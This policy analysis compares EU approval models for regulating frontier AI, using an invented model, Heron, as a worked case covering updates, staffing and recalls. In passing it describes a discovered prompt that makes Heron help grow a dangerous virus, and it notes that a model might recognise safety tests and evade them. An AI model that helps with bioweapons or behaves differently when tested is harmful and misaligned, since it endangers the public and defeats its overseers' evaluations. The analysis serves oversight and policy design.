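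Other proposals are narrower or less advanced. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). A Senate draft from September would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered it much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

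Any of these laws would need a capable regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with so few laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's method over the other two, if Congress funds it.

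None of the bills is law, and any still unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. For now, the United States relies on an agreement between the White House and six companies, which are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement is not binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so an auditor who finds a model unsafe will have no legal power to stop it.

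## One frontier model taken through the four procedures

Heron is an invented model. Its developer, a company in Lyon, trained it with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to sell access through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. The company updates Heron every 60 days. Eight months after filing, it wants to publish the weights of Heron Mini, a smaller model trained partly on Heron's answers. In the fourth month of sales, researchers find a short prompt that makes Heron give a novice useful help growing a dangerous virus.

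No EU agency would have to approve Heron today. The table shows how each procedure would work if legislators applied it to AI models and changed only the technical requirements.

| | EASA-style | EMA-style | ECHA-style | ENISA-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer files | A plan for showing compliance, then the evidence, and proof that the company is a competent design organisation | A full dossier, including raw data | A set of data that grows with training compute | A statement of what the model should withstand, with evidence |
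| Who examines it | The agency's specialists | Teams from national authorities, then a committee | Software and agency staff, who check quality only later and only in some files | A laboratory, then a certification body |
| Who decides | The agency | The Commission | The agency | The certification body, or a national authority at the high level |
| On what test | The model meets the agreed requirements and has no unsafe feature | Its benefits outweigh its risks, on sufficient evidence | The file is complete | The model meets the scheme's requirements, within a stated scope |
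| Days before release | No fixed limit | 226, plus pauses | 21 | None, unless another law requires a certificate |
| What an update triggers | The developer approves minor changes, and the agency approves most major ones | Anything from a later notice to a 90-day assessment | An updated file, while sales continue | A report on a minor change, a new evaluation for a major one |
| Serious danger in month four | The agency orders a repair or suspends the certificate | A committee reviews the danger, and the Commission can suspend the authorisation | The agency demands data, and a member state can take emergency measures | The certification body can suspend the certificate, but sales may continue |
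| Heron Mini's weights | A new certificate | A new application | A new registration, probably with fewer data | A new certificate, valid only for the exact file published |

### Three updates before the first decision

The EMA-style procedure has the longest fixed waiting time. Under the medicines reform, the CHMP has 180 days to give its opinion, and the Commission's stage takes up to 46 days. The agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026) allows 12 days each for sending the opinion, drafting the decision and adopting it, which leaves 10 days for the member states.

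The total is 226 days. Heron's updates are due on days 60, 120 and 180, so three would be waiting when the Commission decided on the original version. In practice there would probably be more:

| Assumption | Days to a decision | Updates due by then |
|---|---|---|
| New legal limits, no pauses | 226 | 3 |
| The same, after a 20-day check of the dossier | 246 | 4 |
| The same, with one 90-day pause for questions | 336 | 5 |
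| EMA's average for medicines in 2025 | 421 | 7 |

The developer could freeze Heron and launch a version that was already more than seven months old, or it could keep replacing the version under assessment, and the assessors would never finish assessing any of them. The reform discourages the second choice by letting the CHMP end an assessment within the first 90 days if the data aren't mature enough.

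The reform also extends rolling review, which EMA used for the COVID-19 vaccines, and calls it *phased review*. Medicines law reserves this for cases such as unmet medical needs and health emergencies, but it would suit any frontier model. An authority could examine the company's security and test environment while Heron was still in training, since neither changes much from one version to the next.

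Aviation law sets no deadline for EASA's decision, but an application for a large aeroplane stays valid for five years, which gives an idea of how long certification can take. The company also needs approval as a design organisation. *EASA Part 21J Third Country Approval From 0 to 36 Months* (2026), by the training firm Sofema Aviation, estimates that a company outside the EU typically takes 24 to 36 months to get this approval from scratch. Heron would go through 12 to 18 updates in that time. A company needs the approval only once, but most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and all of these would be starting from scratch. Legislators would have to give them provisional approval or accept a very long wait before they were approved.

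### Which updates could skip the queue

Medicines law grades changes to an approved product by risk. PharmTech (2025) gives a new company address as an example of Type IA, a safety update as Type IB and a new use for the drug as Type II. Heron's updates might be graded like this:

| Change to Heron | Closest grade | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper servers, with identical answers | Type IA | Make the change and report it within 12 months |
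| Clearer safety instructions for customers | Type IB | Report it first and wait 30 days |
| A new round of training | Type II | Wait for a 60-day assessment |
| Permission to run programs unsupervised | Type II, new use | Wait for a 90-day assessment |

The 12-month limit comes from a guideline published by ŠÚKL, Slovakia's medicines authority, and the assessment periods come from EMA's *Type II variation and worksharing assessment timetables* (2020). According to EMA's *Business process description* (2024), the agency reviews Type IA changes itself, and for the other two types it coordinates assessments by its scientific committees.

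If the assessors ask questions, the company gets 30 days by default to answer and the assessors take another 30 to examine the answers, so a 60-day assessment takes 120 days and a 90-day one takes 150. If the change requires an immediate amendment to the Commission's decision, that can add two months, bringing the longer total to about 210 days.

Nearly all of Heron's updates would involve new training. If each took 120 days to approve, customers would always be two versions behind. That is much better than a new 226-day procedure for every version, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the first authorisation, because these rules apply only to products already authorised. The volume of changes is a problem even for medicines. According to EMA, the guidelines that have applied since 15 January 2026 were revised partly because companies were submitting more and more changes.

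Two newer tools might help more. DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's health department, describes a *platform marketing authorisation* for a medicine with a fixed part and a variable part that the company defines in advance, so that the medicine can be tailored to a particular patient. Heron's fixed part could be its weights and safeguards, and its variable part the instructions and tools that customers add within agreed limits. For retraining, the developer could use a *change management protocol*, in which the authority agrees beforehand how the company will test a planned change. If the tests turn out as planned, the authority reviews the change faster.

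EASA's approach would shorten the queue most. CAA's *21.A.263 Privileges*, the British version of the rule, lets an approved design organisation classify changes as major or minor and approve the minor ones itself. The organisation needs both privileges, and they must cover the part of the design it is changing (EASA, 2019). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) extended the privileges to certain major changes.

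In return, the company has to check its own work. EASA's *21.A.231 Scope* requires one accountable manager, independent verification of the evidence that a design complies, and independent monitoring of the whole system. If Heron's developer had this status, it could release a minor update the same day.

It is hard to decide which updates are minor. In aviation, a minor change is one with no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability and similar characteristics, and engineers can usually calculate these effects. But fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples of insecure code can change its answers on unrelated subjects, so the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect.

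Test results would be a better guide. Suppose an authority has 1,000 standard dangerous tasks, and the approved version of Heron succeeds at 10% of them. An update counts as minor if it raises the success rate by no more than three percentage points. Each update has to be compared with the approved version. If it were compared with the previous version, six updates of two points each would all pass as minor, and Heron would reach 22% within a year without any review. Compared with the approved version, the second update would count as major, because it would bring the rate to 14%, four points above the approved level.

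Even then, two versions with the same underlying rate could differ by about 2.6 points by chance, so a three-point margin is about the smallest that 1,000 tasks can support. The authority should also repeat the tests on some updates itself, because a company that wants to release soon has a strong motive to find that a change is minor.

### The danger in month four

An EASA-style agency could act fastest. According to *Certification of aircraft and related products, parts and appliances* (2013), a standard aviation safety order identifies the unsafe condition and the affected aircraft, and states the required action, the time allowed for it and the date the order takes effect. For Heron, an order could name the virus prompt and the affected versions, and give the developer 24 hours to block the prompt and similar ones. Customers could keep using the rest of the model.

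In an EMA-style system, an urgent review could take 90 days before the Commission decided. That is too slow for a prompt that people can copy, though PRAC could recommend temporary measures. Medicines law lets a company act faster by imposing an *urgent safety restriction* on its own product, which stands unless the authority objects within 24 hours. Any approval system for AI should include this rule, because approval could otherwise delay a repair that the developer was ready to make.

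ECHA can't take a registered chemical off the market, but it could order more tests while Heron stayed on sale. Article 129 of REACH lets a member state take provisional measures if urgent action is essential, and the Commission then has 60 days to accept or reject them. France could block Heron quickly, but the other 26 countries would each have to act or wait for an EU restriction.

Under an ENISA-style scheme, Heron could stay on sale even with its certificate suspended, unless another law required one.

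The fourth month of sales ends about 141 days after filing with registration, and at least 346 days after filing with an EMA-style authorisation. The longer procedure gives assessors time to find the prompt before the public can use Heron, but during that time thousands of curious users and independent researchers aren't looking for it. An authority could get some of both benefits by requiring the developer to give vetted researchers access to Heron during the assessment.

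Heron Mini may have learned the same dangerous answers, and if the researchers found the prompt after the model was published, no procedure could recall the copies. Modified copies are a further problem. EASA states that an aviation company's privileges never extend to designs by others, so anyone else who modifies an aircraft needs separate approval. That works because few workshops can rebuild an aircraft, but thousands of people could fine-tune Heron Mini at home, and most of them would never contact an authority.

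An ENISA-style certificate would at least let careful users recognise the original model. The developer could publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. A hospital could then check that its copy of Heron Mini was the certified one. The hash would not stop people from using a version without safeguards if they wanted one.

### Who would examine Heron

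The figures below are rounded and mostly date from 2024 and 2025.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Who does most of the technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | About 800 | More than €200 million | Its own specialists and the staff of approved companies |
| EMA | About 900 | About €480 million | Assessors in national medicines agencies |
| ECHA | About 600 | About €120 million | Its own staff, and member states for substance evaluation |
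| ENISA | A little over 100 | About €27 million | Expert groups for the schemes, outside laboratories for the products |
| AI Office | More than 125 | €46.5 million set aside at its start | Its own staff, contractors and the scientific panel |

The AI Office is about the same size as ENISA, but only some of its staff work on frontier models because other parts of the office promote AI or supervise other rules. Giving that work to ENISA would not solve this. The European Commission says in its proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act that legislators kept adding to ENISA's tasks without comprehensively revising its resources, which left it unable to give enough priority to its core work.

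Suppose developers submit ten new frontier models a year, and each needs twelve assessors for six months. The authority would need 60 person-years of staff time annually to assess them. If each model then has six updates a year, and each update needs four assessors for two months, the updates add 40 person-years. The total of 100 is equivalent to about an eighth of EASA's staff. If three quarters of the updates were minor and needed no assessment, the total would fall to 70.

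Cost isn't a serious obstacle. At €200,000 per assessor, including offices and computing, 100 assessors would cost €20 million a year, or €2 million per model. *CERTIFIED SAFE* puts the cost of training the most capable models in 2024 at over $100 million and predicts the first billion-dollar training run by 2027. EMA gets about 90% of its income from fees, and an AI authority could do the same.

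Finding the assessors would be much harder. EMA can draw on thousands of experts because every member state had a medicines agency before EMA existed. Britain's agency used to lead about a fifth of EMA's assessments, and when Britain left the EU, agencies in other countries took over its work. Europe has no comparable network for frontier AI. Because the AI Office supervises the models, most countries have had little reason to hire people who can test them.

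Europe has some capacity for evaluating AI to build on. In early 2025 France set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI that connects the country's cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, a measurement laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The Commission has the Joint Research Centre and in 2025 offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help assessing systemic risks. Universities in several countries have strong machine-learning groups, but few of their researchers have tested whether a model can help someone develop biological weapons. Such tests also require biologists and access to sensitive information.

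The largest public team in Europe is probably Britain's AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator in London, are both outside the EU. The EU could pay them to run tests, but it would be awkward to let a foreign government's institute decide whether a French company may sell its product.

The developers employ most of the remaining experts. This favours an EASA-style division of work, in which the company runs the tests and a small public team checks them, but that team must still be skilled enough to notice a misleading test. EU salaries are far below those at leading laboratories, so an authority would probably have to pay above the normal scale, accept that many assessors will leave for industry after a few years, and limit what they may work on next.

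An EMA-style network would need these experts in at least several capitals. An ENISA-style scheme would need them in competing private laboratories, most of which don't exist yet in the EU. An ECHA-style completeness check would need very few. An EASA-style agency would need perhaps 100 in one building, which seems the most realistic way to examine models thoroughly within a few years.

### Registration for all large models, authorisation for a few

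REACH combines registration for most chemicals with authorisation for the most dangerous. An AI version could require developers to register every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and require authorisation only for models with particularly dangerous abilities. Most developers would wait three weeks, and the authority could assign its 100 assessors to the few models that need authorisation.

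Suppose 40 models register in a year and four of them are dangerous enough to need authorisation. The developers' own tests reveal three. The fourth appears harmless in its dossier, passes the completeness check and goes on sale after 21 days. Sorting is therefore the weakest step in this combination, because it relies on dossiers whose quality nobody has yet checked. Developers also have a reason not to test thoroughly, since a worrying result could delay them by 226 days.

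Automated tests are quick enough that the authority could run its own short set on every model in the top compute bands during the three weeks. If these tests also caught three in four dangerous models, independently of the developers' tests, the expected number of misses would fall from one a year to one every four years. But the two sets wouldn't be fully independent, because a model that recognises one as a test may well recognise the other.

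Updates would need to be classified too, because Heron might be harmless enough in January to need only registration but dangerous enough by July to need authorisation. If the law then let the developer sell the July version while its application was pending, as REACH did with lead chromates, authorisation would come too late. The simplest rule would bar the developer from selling the July version until it was authorised, but let the January version stay on sale.

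The developer might register Heron Mini in a low compute band, although it was distilled from a much stronger model. Its dossier should include the tests that the stronger model had to pass, and the authority should examine the results before the developer publishes the weights.

### Outside certification and a central power to withdraw

In the other combination, an accredited evaluator would have to certify Heron before its release, and the Commission could later restrict or withdraw it. Notified bodies already certify many medical devices this way, although national authorities hold most of the powers to withdraw them. Several evaluators could work in parallel, so models would not all wait in a single queue. In theory, the public bodies involved could stay fairly small.

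The French breast implant scandal shows where this can fail. From 2001, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, inspected the company's quality system, but it announced its visits and PIP hid the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, though they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. The EU has since made unannounced inspections compulsory for medical devices.

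The authorities had the power to take the implants off the market at any time, but for nine years they didn't know they needed to. An AI Office that left all the testing to outside evaluators could end up in the same position with Heron. The people who understood the model best would work for a firm that the developer had chosen and paid, and a report of danger in month four would lead people to ask why the firm had missed it before launch.

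Part of this is easy to fix. The AI Office could assign an evaluator to each model and pay it from a common fund, as EMA pays national agencies out of companies' fees. It could receive the raw results when the developer does, and repeat the evaluation of two of the ten models each year, chosen at random. Each repeat would take twelve assessors six months, so the two would take only 12 person-years, and every evaluator would know that its work might be checked.

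The Commission may not dare to use its power to withdraw. By month four, banks, hospitals and software companies might depend on Heron, and switching it off could damage them immediately, while the harm from the virus prompt would still be only a possibility. The Commission would therefore also need the power to issue something like an aviation order, requiring a specific fault to be repaired by a deadline, with withdrawal as the penalty for missing it.
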